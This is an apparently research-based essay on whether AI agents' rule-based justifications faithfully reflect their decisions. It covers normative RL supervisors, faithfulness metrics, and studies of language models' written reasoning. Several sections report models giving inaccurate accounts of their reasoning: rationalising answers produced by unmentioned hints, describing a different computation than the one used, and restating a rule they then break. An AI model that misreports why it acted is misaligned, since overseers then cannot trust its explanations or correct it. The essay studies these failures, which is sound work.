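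Suppose the supervisor removes north and Pac-Man goes east. If someone asks why Pac-Man didn't go north, it can cite the norm, and the citation is faithful by construction because the supervisor removed north after proving that it violated the norm. But the norm doesn't explain why Pac-Man went east rather than west, which was also open. That choice depended on a learned value. Similarly, the theft rule doesn't answer the user's question about the glasses and the watch.

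Even the answer about north is only that going that way might have led Pac-Man to eat a ghost. Pac-Man doesn't know where the ghost will move next, so the researchers treat any action that could reasonably lead to eating it as a violation.

Pac-Man's policy might have preferred east to north even without the norm. An engineer can check this with little computation by having the policy rank all five actions, including those the supervisor removed. If north comes first, the norm changed the move. A later paper by Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues (2022), *Enforcing ethical goals over reinforcement-learning policies*, describes a supervisor that corrects the policy's choice only when it violates a norm, and that logs violations and the conditions in which they occur. With a log of every correction, the agent could truthfully report that it would otherwise have gone north.

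When every available action breaks a norm, the supervisor scores each action by the number of norms it complies with minus the number it violates, and recommends the action with the highest score. An agent that follows this recommendation can truthfully say that no available action scored higher. But the score counts all norms equally, so it doesn't show that the agent did the least harm.

A filter that checks one move at a time also can't explain how the agent got into such a position. *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (Neufeld, 2022) describes how Pac-Man can end up between two scared ghosts and have to eat one of them. Another of Neufeld's examples is a self-driving car on a road that leads through private land. When the car reaches the boundary, the supervisor forbids it to enter, so it has to turn back and find another route. The ban explains why the car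 turned back, but no norm explains why it took that road in the first place.

Baum and colleagues' rule check, which they call a moral shield, is also a filter. If two duties conflict and neither has priority, the agent picks one consistent set of duties at random. In their example, the parcel robot has learned to rescue a drowning person and to wait for someone standing on the bridge in its way, but not which duty comes first. It randomly picks waiting, so the shield removes the step towards the drowning person and leaves five other actions.

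If someone asks why the robot didn't attempt a rescue, it should say that two duties conflicted and that it had no rule for choosing between them. A supervisor can also learn from this answer what to correct. The duty to wait did remove the step, so the robot could reply, "Because there was a person on the bridge." But that reply would leave out that the duty to rescue would have removed waiting if the random choice had gone the other way.

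A shield is enough to keep the robot from pushing people off the bridge, but a rescue takes a series of moves. Dargasz therefore has a separate neural network carry out the rescue whenever the robot's reasoning unit infers a duty to rescue someone. The robot can truthfully say that it interrupted its delivery because someone was in the water, but the rule can't explain the robot's path to that person, because the network chose every step.

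### Values that are only estimates

Exact planning is slow, so agents with large problems often use estimates. Suppose a robot's score for any plan may be off by up to 0.3, and it scores one plan −1.0 and another −1.4. It chooses the first, but the true scores could be −1.3 and −1.1, which would make the first plan worse by 0.2. The gap of 0.4 is larger than the possible error in either score, but the two errors can go in opposite directions. If each score may be off by up to ε, the difference between two scores may be off by up to 2ε, so the higher-scoring plan is certain to be better only if the gap is larger than 2ε, which is 0.6 here.

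The robot acted on its estimates, so it can still report which rule made the difference. But it can't say that the other plan was actually worse unless the gap between the estimates is larger than their errors could account for. Errors of this size are far too small to reverse the double-restraint robot's 7-point lead.

Strict priorities make small errors more serious. The hybrids that Alcaraz describes put expected violations before expected reward. If two actions are equal but such an agent has learned values of 0.999 and 0.998 for them, it discards one because of that small error. If it then cited a norm to explain its choice, it would be presenting an error from incomplete learning as a moral difference.

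Alcaraz's solution is a tolerance margin. The thesis gives an example with three actions:

| Action | Expected violations | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|
| a | 0 | 10 |
| b | 1 | 20 |
| c | 0.2 | 15 |

Under strict priority the agent chooses a. With a margin of 0.3 it keeps both a and c, then chooses c for its higher reward. The margin keeps the agent from acting on false differences in expected violations, but it also makes the agent ignore real differences of 0.3 or less. An agent that chose c therefore can't say that c had the fewest expected violations, only that no action had fewer by more than 0.3 and that reward decided among the actions it kept.

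Discounting gives later violations less weight, which can also make an agent's count of violations misleading. With γ = 0.9, two thefts ten steps from now count for about 0.7 of a theft now. A robot that planned this way would choose the two later thefts over one now, and would be wrong if it said that its plan broke fewer rules. For tasks that end, Alcaraz recommends setting γ to 1 when the agent learns about violations, so that distant ones keep their full weight.

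Engineers would not solve these problems by running an exact planner afterwards just to produce explanations. Suppose it confirms that plan A was better than plan B because B involved a theft. The robot's own fast planner may have chosen A only because it ran out of time before considering B. The exact planner's explanation would then correctly justify A but give a false account of how the robot chose it. Rudin's objection to stand-in models applies here, even though this stand-in plans better than the original. If the two planners disagree, the exact one can show that the robot made a mistake, but not what caused it.

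An approximate planner's own records are a better source. Monte Carlo tree search, a widely used method, simulates many possible futures and spends more simulations on moves that have gone well so far. Lu, Bahavarnia and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Template-Free Explainability for Monte Carlo Tree Search*, record the search's tree of moves and have a language model answer questions from it. The tree gives the number of times the search visited each move, the move's estimated value and information about risk. If the tree doesn't contain enough evidence for an answer, the system extends it.

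An answer such as "I simulated that route four times, and two of those runs broke a rule" could be faithful, because those results were available when the agent made its decision. Simulations run after the question can help to judge the decision, but they didn't influence it. An answer that mixed the two could imply that the agent knew the later results when it acted. The language model could also misreport what is in the search tree.

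### When outcomes depend on chance

Kasenberg and colleagues' explanation method requires a deterministic environment. To see what goes wrong otherwise, suppose the user wants only the glasses, and the shop has two tills. The self-checkout fails to register one payment in fifty, and the robot then leaves with unpaid goods. The staffed till registers every payment, but the queue is so long that one time in ten the shop closes before the robot can pay, and the robot leaves with nothing.

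| Plan | Expected thefts | Expected items left behind |
|---|---|---|
| Self-checkout | 0.02 | 0 |
| Staffed till | 0 | 0.1 |
| Leave at once | 0 | 1 |

The rule against theft has priority, so the robot joins the queue, but this time the shop closes early. When the user asks why it didn't use the self-checkout, the robot must compare its trip with an alternative. The most likely alternative is one in which the payment goes through. On that trip the robot breaks no rule and brings home the glasses, so its actual choice looks like a mistake.

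The robot could instead pick the trip in which the payment fails. That would support its citation, but choosing the bad outcome in this way would make any risk look like a certainty. A single trip can't represent a plan with several possible outcomes, so the robot has to compare the two rows of the table. It can truthfully say that the self-checkout had a 2% risk of theft and the queue had none, but not that using the self-checkout would have been stealing, because that would be false 49 times out of 50.

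Suppose the staffed till also fails, say once in a million payments. Leaving at once is then the only plan with no risk of theft, so a robot that puts avoiding theft strictly first will always leave with nothing. Something similar happened when Neufeld gave a norm strict priority in a large Pac-Man maze. The agent stayed at its starting point, where it had no chance of eating a ghost. "I am not moving because I might eat a ghost" would have been a faithful explanation, and it would have shown the designer what to change.

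A robot that weights its rules instead of ranking them strictly may accept a small risk of committing theft and then be unlucky. It has then broken its rule against theft, even though its plan was a good one. An honest answer would report both that the theft happened and that the robot had considered the rule and accepted a low risk of breaking it, because neither fact rules out the other.

### Rules that shaped the training

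Some agents learn from rules and then act without consulting them. In Neufeld's hybrid design, the supervisor reports violations during training but removes no actions, and the agent receives a penalty of −1 for each violation. The agent can then play without the supervisor.

Neufeld tested this on a small grid with one ghost, training each agent for 9,000 games and testing it on 1,000 more. The two training methods that used penalties gave identical results, so the table combines them.

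| Penalties in training | Supervisor during play | Games won | Ghosts eaten per game |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 68.5% | 0.851 |
| Yes | No | 82.0% | 0.142 |
| No | Yes | 46.6% | 0 |
| Yes | Yes | 86.3% | 0.001 |

Training with penalties cut the number of ghosts eaten by five sixths, so the norm clearly affected what the agent learned. But without a supervisor, the agent still ate about one ghost in every seven games. If it avoids a ghost and cites the norm as its reason, it is at best describing its training, because nothing in the agent checked the norm before that move. With both penalties and a supervisor, the agent won most often and ate almost no ghosts, and it could again say truthfully that a norm had ruled out a particular move.

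These agents used a table of values, and in larger mazes a weighted sum of features. Using a neural network trained on the same penalties wouldn't change how decisions relate to the rules, because the network would also act on numbers that the rules helped to produce. Knoks and Slavkovik note that for an agent trained by human feedback, there is no real justification beyond the uninformative "it maximized the reward". Designers can say a little more about an agent trained on rules, because they know which rules generated the penalties.

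An agent that has learned to avoid violations may still be unable to identify which rule applied. In an example from Alcaraz, a self-driving taxi picking up a customer can stop on the road, for an expected reward of 100, or drive on to a nearby parking space at 30, 50 or 70 km/h, for 40, 60 or 80. Stopping on the road breaks a parking rule, and driving at 70 km/h breaks the speed limit. The taxi has learned to expect one violation from each of these and none from the other two options, so it drives at 50 km/h. But its learned values contain the same −1 for illegal parking as for speeding. If someone asks why it didn't stop on the road, those values don't show that the parking rule was the reason. Alcaraz points out that designers could give each rule its own signal, which would let the agent learn the rules separately.

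The taxi's penalties come from Alcaraz's panel of advisers, here representing the taxi company and the police. Engineers can remove the advisers after training to keep each party's information private, then reconnect them if the taxi causes an accident to determine which norms applied at that moment. Alcaraz expects this to give investigators "hints" about what led to the action. It can give only hints, because the advisers were disconnected when the taxi made its decision.

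One of Neufeld's experiments shows that such a reconstruction can go badly wrong. In a larger maze with a blue ghost and an orange one, the norms required Pac-Man to be benevolent, and eating either ghost counted as a failure of benevolence. Neufeld then added explicit permission to eat the blue ghost and trained an agent on the new norms. It ate only 0.018 blue ghosts and 0.017 orange ones per game. The agent's features recorded how many ghosts were nearby but not their colour, so it could not learn to treat the two differently. With separate features for the two colours, it ate 0.813 blue ghosts and 0.020 orange ones per game.

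The colour-blind agent left a blue ghost alone because it could not tell blue ghosts from orange ones. If someone had asked why, the answer "Because eating it would not be benevolent" would sound right and would cite a norm from the agent's training, but the permission overrides that norm for blue ghosts.

The norms may also change after training. According to an article on AIhub, a website about AI research, agents trained with a related method that enforces norms through penalties need retraining whenever the norms change. If a company updates its rulebook but doesn't retrain its robot, a program that writes justifications from the rulebook will cite rules the robot never learned. The article also notes that the method doesn't guarantee that the best policy minimises violations.

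### What each agent can claim

For each kind of agent, the table gives a statement it could truthfully make and one that claims too much. The second row covers the double-restraint robot.

| Agent | True claim | Overclaim |
|---|---|---|
| Learned reward below the rules | "Taking both items would have broken a more important rule." | "A rule made me prefer the glasses to the watch." |
| Learned reward added to the rules | "The theft penalty alone outweighed the missing item." | "Without that rule, I would have stolen." |
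| Rule filter over a learned policy | "The norm removed north from my options." | "The norm made me go east." |
| Approximate planner | "In my estimates, this rule tipped the balance." | "The other plan was worse", when the gap is within the possible error |
| Exact planner in a world with chance | "The self-checkout had a higher risk of theft." | "Using the self-checkout would have been stealing." |
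| Policy trained on rule-based reward | "My training penalised this kind of action." | "I rejected this action because I checked the rule." |

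## Whether outside tests can tell a faithful citation from an unfaithful one

The owner of a shopping robot may be unable to read its program, because the manufacturer keeps it secret or because it is a neural network. If the robot says it left the watch because taking it would have been stealing, the owner can check that claim only against the robot's behaviour. The owner could record many trips and look for the rule that fits them best, or change something about a trip and see whether the robot still leaves the watch.

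### Fitting rules to recorded behaviour

Several research groups describe opaque agents with formulas in temporal logic, the notation also used for the shopping robot's rules. *A Framework for Understanding and Visualizing Strategies of RL Agents* (2022) points out that such formulas, unlike a reward function or a neural network, translate into short sentences and carry over to new environments.

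Researchers usually treat the search for a formula as a sorting task. They collect some runs from the agent they want to explain and others from a different agent, then look for a formula that is true of the first set and false of the second. Yuasa, Sreenivas and Tran (2025), in *Neuro-Symbolic Generation of Explanations for Robot Policies with Weighted Signal Temporal Logic*, do this with a neural network called TLNet. Its formulas have two halves:

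**F**(task) ∧ **G**(constraints)

A run satisfies the formula if the agent eventually completes the task and always respects the constraints. Each half of the formula combines simple statements that compare a measured quantity with a threshold, and the network's weights represent how important each statement is. For every run, the network computes a number that is positive if the run satisfies the formula and negative if it doesn't. Training adjusts the weights until the agent's own runs score high and the other runs score low. The program then repeatedly removes the smallest weights and retrains, so that the formula ends up short enough to read.

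Earlier methods sorted runs accurately, but their formulas often contained unnecessary statements or were so loose that they revealed little about the agent. The same data could also yield different formulas when researchers changed only the random numbers used to start training. Yuasa and colleagues therefore score formulas for conciseness, consistency and strictness as well as accuracy, and TLNet scored better than earlier methods on these measures in three simulated environments.

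A formula can score well on all four and still not be the rule the agent follows. The robot that avoids the door alarm never leaves with unpaid goods while the alarm works, so "never leave with unpaid goods" describes its trips accurately, concisely and strictly.

The result also depends on which other agent is used for comparison. TLNet first discards statements that hold about equally often in both sets of runs, because they don't help tell the two sets apart. Suppose an owner compares the shopping robot with another honest robot that always buys the watch. Neither ever leaves with unpaid goods, so the program discards payment and describes the shopping robot by its choice of glasses. If the other robot were a thief, payment would become the main difference, even though the shopping robot's trips and its reasons for them would be the same.

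Yuasa, Tran and Sreenivas (2023), in *On Generating Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Policies*, had already criticised this dependence on the data. They propose a formula, train a new policy to satisfy it, and compare how likely the new policy and the agent are to take each action in a sample of states. They then try similar formulas, moving to one if its policy matches the agent better, and stop when none does. This requires the agent's action probabilities but not an understanding of its program. The probabilities can reveal things that a record of trips hides. For example, a robot that picks the glasses with probability 0.51 and the watch with probability 0.49 hardly favours either, but a record of one trip would show only which one it bought.

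A close match shows that training on the formula could produce the agent's behaviour, but training on a different formula might produce it too, so researchers often add a second criterion. *Interpretable Apprenticeship Learning with Temporal Logic Specifications* weighs how well a formula fits against how complex it is. *Information-Guided Temporal Logic Inference with Prior Knowledge* (Xu, Ornik and colleagues, 2018) favours formulas that add to what the user already knows. A preference for simplicity would exclude quaddition, but it would do little to separate "never steal" from "never set off the alarm", because the two rules are about equally simple.

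Someone who already has a list of the agent's rules can run a narrower check. *Pointwise-in-Time Explanation for Linear Temporal Logic Rules* (Brindise and Langbort, 2023) labels each rule as active, satisfied, inactive or violated at each moment of a plan. The rule "if raining, open umbrella" is inactive when there is no rain, so an agent that cites it on a dry day is wrong. This check catches citations of rules that didn't apply, but it would not catch the alarm-avoiding robot citing a rule against theft, because that rule is active throughout the trip even though the robot has never had it.

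### What fidelity leaves out

Researchers can also fit a stand-in model, of the kind Rudin criticised, to the agent's choices. This model may be a short list of rules or a finite-state machine. *Learning Probabilistic Temporal Logic Specifications for Stochastic Systems* (2025) mentions that researchers have extracted finite-state machines from neural policies. The stand-in's fidelity, the share of situations in which it chooses the same action as the agent, can be high even if the agent follows a different rule.

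Suppose the door alarm is broken on 10 of 1,000 trips, and the alarm-avoiding robot notices each time and steals. A stand-in with the rule "never leave with unpaid goods" matches the robot on the other 990 trips, for a fidelity of 99%. An owner who reads the stand-in's rule would conclude that the robot is honest. Fidelity across all trips is high because both rules lead to the same behaviour on most of them, but it would be zero if the owner tested only trips with a broken alarm.

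Fidelity can also be low for a rule that the agent really uses. On every trip, the original shopping robot applies its rule to bring everything, but a stand-in with only that rule would steal whenever money was short. Fidelity may also be lower for whole trips than for single moves. If a stand-in matches 99% of moves and its errors are independent, it matches all 20 moves of a trip 82% of the time.

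### Removing or keeping the cited material

More informative tests change the input and watch the output. Researchers developed the best-known measures for models that classify text or other data, where an explanation singles out parts of the input. Let *s*(*x*) be the model's score for its answer to input *x*, for example the probability it gives that answer, and let *R* be the parts the explanation cites. Shanklin and colleagues compare three measures:

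sufficiency = *s*(*x*) − *s*(only *R*)

comprehensiveness = *s*(*x*) − *s*(*x* without *R*)

infidelity = average of (predicted fall in score − actual fall in score)²

Sufficiency is how much the score drops when a tester keeps only the cited material, so lower is better, despite the name. Comprehensiveness is how much the score drops when the tester removes that material, so higher is better. Infidelity applies to explanations that give each feature a number. The tester makes many small changes to the input, uses the numbers to predict how far the score will fall each time, and averages the squared errors, so lower is better.

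Sufficiency and comprehensiveness are graded versions of the sufficiency and deletion tests for rules, because they measure how far the score moves rather than whether the decision changes.

Shanklin and colleagues prove that any two of these measures can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. Their example has four features, all present, and a score of 20. The score depends on which features a tester keeps:

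| Features kept | Score |
|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | 20 |
| 2, 3, 4 | 8 |
| 1, 3, 4 | 17 |
| 1, 2, 4 | 18 |
| 1, 2, 3 | 19 |
| 1, 2 | 1 |
| 2, 3 | 7 |
| 3, 4 | 6 |
| 1, 4 | 5 |

Three explanations give each feature a number for its importance, and each explanation cites the two features with the highest numbers.

| Explanation | Numbers for features 1–4 | Cites | Infidelity (low is good) | Sufficiency (low is good) | Comprehensiveness (high is good) |
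|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12, 3, 2, 1 | 1 and 2 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| B | 2, 4, 3, 1 | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| C | 2, 1, 4, 3 | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

The tester measures infidelity by removing one feature at a time. Removing feature 1 lowers the score by 12, and removing feature 2, 3 or 4 lowers it by 3, 2 or 1 respectively. Explanation A predicts these falls exactly. But A does worst on sufficiency, because features 1 and 2 on their own keep only 1 of the 20 points, and B does best, because features 2 and 3 keep 7. C does best on comprehensiveness, because removing features 3 and 4 leaves a score of 1.

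An auditor would therefore prefer A when judging by infidelity and B when judging by sufficiency. The example doesn't rely on an odd scoring function, because adding a feature never lowers the score.

### Why the measures disagree

Shanklin and colleagues propose a framework that treats every such measure as three choices by its designer: which altered inputs to compare with the original, what result counts as agreement with the explanation, and how to combine the results into one number. Sufficiency uses a single comparison, with the input cut down to the cited features, and counts a high remaining score as agreement. Infidelity uses many comparisons, counts accurate predictions as agreement, and averages the results. Shanklin and colleagues rewrite eight published measures in this form without changing how any of them ranks explanations.

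Some researchers have concluded from such conflicts that the measures are too unreliable to use. Shanklin and colleagues reply that each measure correctly computes its own quantity, and that the measures conflict because the explanations leave unclear what is being claimed. An explanation that lists "features 3 and 4" could mean that the answer depended on those features or that they were enough to produce it. An auditor has to decide which claim matters for the task, such as checking the notices that lenders send to people they refuse.

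Their diagnosis fits the example well, since A, B and C each succeed at a different task. It also suggests that a justification in words has an advantage over a list of features, because a robot can say "that rule alone was enough" or "without that rule I would have taken it", which are different claims and need different tests.

### When the cited item is a rule

Shanklin and colleagues limit their framework to tests that change the input and leave the model fixed, such as removing a word from a text. Deleting a rule from a planner falls outside the framework because it produces a different agent.

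Keeping only the cited material also works differently for rules. A model can still score an input reduced to two features, but an agent given only a ban on theft has no reason to buy the glasses rather than leave with nothing, because a ban only rules actions out.

For an engineer with access to the program, the measures can still be calculated if the score is plan A's lead over plan B. The three robots that add everything into one score give these results for the rule against theft:

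| Robot | A's lead | Lead without the rule | Comprehensiveness | Lead with only the rule | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single restraint | 2 | −3 | 5 | 5 | −3 |
| Double restraint | 7 | 2 | 5 | 5 | 2 |
| Weak rule | 2.5 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2 |

Comprehensiveness, the fall in A's lead when the engineer deletes the rule, again fails to separate the single-restraint and double-restraint robots. Sufficiency gives the same figure for the double-restraint robot, whose rule alone could outweigh the missing item, and the weak-rule robot, whose rule could not. Suppose the engineer keeps only the rule and whatever counted against plan A. For all three robots that includes the missing item, worth 1 point, and for the single-restraint robot it also includes the learned term, worth 2. A's lead is then 2 for the single-restraint robot, 4 for the double-restraint robot and −0.5 for the weak-rule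 robot, and their sufficiency figures are 0, 3 and 3. The last two still tie, although the double-restraint robot would choose plan A and the weak-rule robot would choose plan B. To judge whether a rule decided an action, an engineer should therefore look at the action as well as the change in score.

An owner without access to the program can't calculate any of this, but can still see what each robot does when the watch is a free gift. The single-restraint robot takes it. The other two also take it if their learned terms counted against plan B only because the watch was unpaid for. In that case, all three robots take the watch only when it is free.

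This test shows that each robot's choice depended on whether it had to pay. In that sense all three could truthfully say that they left the watch because taking it would have been stealing. The test can't show whether a written rule or a learned habit kept a robot from stealing. If the weak-rule robot says that its written rule kept it honest, the owner has no way to discover that this is false. The mistake may not matter to an owner who only wants to predict ordinary trips, but it would matter to an engineer about to retrain the learned term, because the weak-rule robot might then start to steal.

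In Lequen (2026), a user states a preference in temporal logic, and the method generates an alternative policy that takes it into account. This shows the user how the agent would behave with that preference, which is useful for changing an agent but doesn't establish which rules it already had.

In a language model, a rule can also be an input, because a user can write it into the prompt. A tester can delete that text as easily as any other, but the model's answer may stay the same if it also learned the rule in training.

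### Four requirements for written reasoning

Barez and colleagues combine several of these tests in their four conditions for a model's written reasoning: causal relevance, causal dependence, completeness and soundness.

A step lacks causal relevance if a tester can replace it with its opposite and get the same answer.

Causal dependence requires that the stated reasoning led to the conclusion. Suppose a model is asked to find the perimeter of a right triangle with legs of 5 cm and 12 cm. It correctly calculates the third side as 13 cm, but the prompt contains a false hint that the three sides add up to 32 cm. If the model copies 32 as its answer without mentioning the hint, the written steps did not lead to the answer.

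Completeness requires the reasoning to describe the critical causes, but it needn't describe every internal computation. Soundness, which is required less strictly, means that the reasoning meets standards such as those of logic or law. A robot with a mistaken norm can satisfy the other three conditions by citing that norm.

They also sort known failures by how a tester could detect them:

| Failure | Conditions it breaks | How to detect it |
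|---|---|---|
| The model rationalises an answer that a hint or bias produced | Relevance, dependence, completeness | Add a hint or reorder the options and compare answers |
| The model corrects an error without saying so | Relevance, completeness, soundness | Read the steps for inconsistencies |
| The model uses a shortcut it doesn't report | Completeness | Examine the model's internal activity |

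Outside tests catch the failure in the first row. Barez and colleagues summarise experiments by Chen and colleagues on two models from early 2025, in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged a hint only about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 only about 39%. They note other researchers' warning that such tests can overstate unfaithfulness, but still consider the remaining risk serious.

The example in the last row shows a limit on what any outside test can establish. Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 partly by lookup but said it had added digit by digit. Its answer was right and its explanation was coherent, so the output did not reveal the lookup. A tester who suspects a particular hidden cause can vary it and may show that an explanation is false, but an explanation that passes has been checked only against the causes someone thought to test.

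### Training models to mention what changed their answers

If testers can detect an unmentioned cause by changing the input, they can also reward a model for mentioning it. Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026) tried this with two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*.

They ask a model a multiple-choice question, insert something into the question and ask again. The insertion is influential if the answer changes. The explanation of the second answer is faithful if it mentions an influential insertion or leaves out one that had no influence:

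*r* = 1 if (the answer changed) = (the explanation mentions the insertion), otherwise 0

Some insertions are single words placed at random, such as "secretly", and others are opinions that favour a wrong answer, such as "My teacher believes the answer is B." The model answers first and explains afterwards, and reinforcement learning rewards the explanation with *r*. Cheah and colleagues then measure the result by calculating the correlation between influence and mention over a whole dataset. The correlation is 1 if the model mentions exactly the insertions that changed its answer, and about 0 if its mentions are unrelated to influence.

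The table shows this correlation before and after training. The familiar datasets supplied the training questions, though the tests used different questions from them.

| Insertion and test | Llama before | Llama after | Qwen before | Qwen after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opinions, familiar datasets | 0.038 | 0.664 | 0.058 | 0.607 |
| Opinions, new datasets | 0.012 | 0.246 | 0.048 | 0.691 |
| Random words, familiar datasets | 0.048 | 0.536 | 0.210 | 0.404 |
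| Random words, new datasets | −0.073 | 0.070 | 0.069 | 0.093 |

The ability to report the influence of opinions carried over to new datasets, strongly in Qwen and more weakly in Llama. For random words, almost none of the gain carried over.

Training on one kind of insertion also helped little with the other. After training on opinions, Llama's correlation for random words rose from 0.048 to 0.178, but Qwen's stayed at about 0.21. After training on random words, neither model improved noticeably with opinions on the familiar datasets. (The paper's text attributes the 0.178 figure to training on random words, but its results table gives the direction described here.) A model that had learned to recognise its own reasons in general should have done better. The results fit a narrower skill, such as knowing that a teacher's opinion tends to sway its answers.

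Cheah and colleagues also trained models to predict, with a yes or no, whether an insertion had changed their answer. The models learned to do this on familiar material, but they still failed to mention the insertion when asked to explain an answer. A model can therefore have information about what influenced its answer and leave that information out of its explanation.

Some of the measured gain may not be a gain in faithfulness. The researchers determined only once, before training, which insertions influenced the model's answers. Training can change a model's answers too, so a word that used to change the answer might no longer do so, and the reward would then favour a false report. The researchers did not measure how often this happened.

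The definition of a mention is also broad. In one example, the word "tutorially" changed a model's prediction about what Remy, who is in a hurry to give directions, will want to do next. The new answer was that Remy needed to make sure the directions were accurate. One trained model explained that Remy would continue without worrying about whether they were accurate or "organized in a tutorially fashion". The explanation earned the full reward because it contains the word. But the model didn't say that the word affected its answer, and its explanation contradicts that answer.

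The definition of influence would cause a further problem for citations of rules. It treats a cause as influential only if deleting it would change the decision, so a cause with a backup counts as having no influence. The same reward would train the double-restraint robot never to cite its rule against theft, even though that rule was enough by itself to stop it from stealing.

Even so, the results for opinions suggest that reasons given after a decision need not be fabrications. The trained models wrote their explanations after answering, and on familiar questions their mentions were considerably better than guesses. On the causal view, such a report can be correct whatever process produced it. The evidence for trusting it is the model's record on similar cases, and the poor transfer suggests that those cases may need to be very similar.

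### What a plausible reason deserves credit for

Wenshuo Wang argued in May 2026 that researchers credit language models with more than their tests show. Wang was writing about models that explain human choices, but the argument applies to any program that writes reasons for a decision made elsewhere. A model that predicts choices can be credited with prediction, and one that writes sensible reasons for them with generating rationales. Neither ability is enough to credit a model with explanation, which requires evidence that its reasons track whatever produced the choice.

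Suppose a model correctly predicts that people will refuse certain gambles and attributes the refusals to loss aversion, the tendency to weigh losses more heavily than equal gains. People might also refuse because they dislike risk of any kind. To separate the two explanations, Wang suggests changing the reference point from which people count gains and losses, or using pairs of gambles for which the explanations predict different choices. Researchers should also compare the model with a weaker one, such as a program that is given someone's choice and then composes a reason for it. If they tell this program that the person accepted the gamble and it produces an equally convincing reason, then a convincing reason is not evidence that a model has explained the choice.

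The best reply is that people want explanations so they can use them. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025) proposes valuing an explanation by how much it improves decisions. One of its examples is a doctor deciding whether to order a biopsy. By this standard, a program's comment about a shadow on an X-ray would have value if it led the doctor to look again and decide better, even if the comment was unfaithful because the program had based its prediction on something else.

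Wang accepts that rationales can be useful in this way and objects only to calling them explanations of the decision. The practical case for plausible rationales is also weaker than it may sound. Guo and colleagues cite an analysis of 370 studies of people making decisions with AI help, which found that adding an explanation did not significantly improve the decisions.

Their approach also shows when faithfulness matters. They prove that an ideal decision-maker who already has a model's input and output gains nothing from an explanation computed from those alone. Such an explanation can help only people who would otherwise overlook or misuse some of the information, as the doctor might have overlooked the shadow.

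Suppose an owner is deciding whether to send a robot to a shop with a broken alarm. A text generator that sees only the robot's past trips can write a good defence of them, but that defence can't give an ideal observer any evidence about the robot's rules beyond the trips themselves. A justification computed from the robot's own rules can add evidence, because two robots that made the same trips could give different justifications.

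## Whether language models decide by the rules they cite

A language model has no list of weighted rules from which a program could compute its justifications. But developers have trained models on written rules, and some models now cite those rules when they explain their actions. Researchers need experiments to find out whether the rules also determine those actions.

### How models came to cite written rules

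In 2022, researchers at Anthropic introduced constitutional AI, which trains a model with a short list of written principles. The model criticises its own answers against a principle, rewrites them, and learns from the rewritten versions. A model then uses the principles to choose the better answer in each pair, and these choices supply the reward for further training.

Deliberative alignment, which OpenAI introduced in 2024, trains a model to reason about rules in its chain of thought. Pathmanathan and Huang (2026) describe the method in *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*. Developers give a strong reasoning model a request and the relevant safety policies, and the model writes its reasoning and an answer. The developers remove the policies from these examples, filter out those with poor answers, and train the same model or another one on the rest. The trained model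 learns to recall the policies without being shown them. Developers often then train it further with reinforcement learning.

OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-20B was trained this way. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi, 2025) includes a transcript in which a user asks the model how to equip an illegal drug laboratory. In its chain of thought, the model cites a policy on "illicit behavior", classifies the request as disallowed and concludes that it must refuse.

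A model can learn to write such reasoning without always acting on it. Pathmanathan and Huang trained six models on reasoning from seven others, and the trained models still gave some harmful answers, often after reasoning about safety. When the researchers put each request to a model eight times, many requests that had once drawn a harmful answer drew a safe one more than half the time. The training had not fully replaced the models' earlier behaviour. During harmful answers, a trained model's internal state was closer to that of the same model before training. The researchers then picked the answer whose internal state was least like the old model's from each set of eight, which cut the success rate of attacks by about 28% to 35% on average across three test sets.

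### Poker players that restate a rule and break it

Wang's poker experiments test separately whether a model's decision follows from its rule and whether its action follows from its decision. The models were Claude Haiku 4.5, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and DeepSeek-Reasoner, which was trained to reason at length before answering.

The models nearly always did what they had said they would do. When they wrote their decision on a separate line, the action contradicted it in 0.7% of cases for Haiku, 1.8% for Gemini and 1.4% for DeepSeek. Wang also tried a cruder method, using a program to search the models' free text for phrases such as "should raise". This method found apparent contradictions in 26.4% of cases for Haiku and 22.0% for Gemini, but most were not real. A model might write that it could call but that raising is stronger, and the program often picked out the rejected option.

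The step from rule to decision was less reliable. The prompt supplied the rule, and the model had to copy it out along with its own estimates before deciding. Wang compared each decision with a reference action, found by applying the same rule to a chance of winning estimated from 500 simulations. Of the 1,928 Haiku decisions that a program could read in full, 62.1% matched the reference action. The table shows the causes of the errors that Wang could diagnose.

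| Cause of the error | Claude Haiku 4.5 (653 errors) | DeepSeek-Reasoner (466 errors) |
|---|---|---|
| The estimated chance of winning was off by more than 0.15 | 37.8% | 51.5% |
| The decision contradicted the model's own restated rule | 33.4% | 8.4% |
| The hand was close to a threshold | 28.8% | 40.1% |

The middle row covers 218 of Haiku's decisions (11.3%) and 3.1% of DeepSeek's. These figures don't depend on whether the rule is good poker strategy, because Wang checked each decision against the model's own numbers.

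One of the 218 is the hand in which Haiku restated a rule that required a raise and then called. It added, "Raising is not justified given the hand's marginal strength against multiple opponents." The rule mentions neither marginal strength nor the number of opponents. The restated rule was not the reason for the call, though the comment may contain the real reason.

In 99.5% of the 218 cases, Haiku was too cautious, calling, checking or folding when its rule required a raise. Wang argues that a model unable to compare two numbers would err in both directions, so something else must be overriding the rule. This argument is weak because raising is the boldest action available. Any departure from a rule that requires a raise is therefore cautious, and the asymmetry may partly reflect how often the rule required one. The size of the gaps is better evidence, since Haiku's own estimate exceeded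 the threshold for raising by 0.19 on average, which is too large to be an arithmetic slip.

Wang then told the model to apply the rule mechanically. In a new run, decisions that contradicted the rule fell from 13.9% with the ordinary prompt to 6.8% with the new one, and agreement with the reference rose from 60.6% to 68.8%. So Haiku could apply the rule in many of the cases where it would otherwise have broken it. The new prompt included both a ban on comments about the quality of the hand and an instruction that the model "MUST raise" above the threshold, so we can't tell which of the two helped. Nearly all the remaining contradictions were still cautious.

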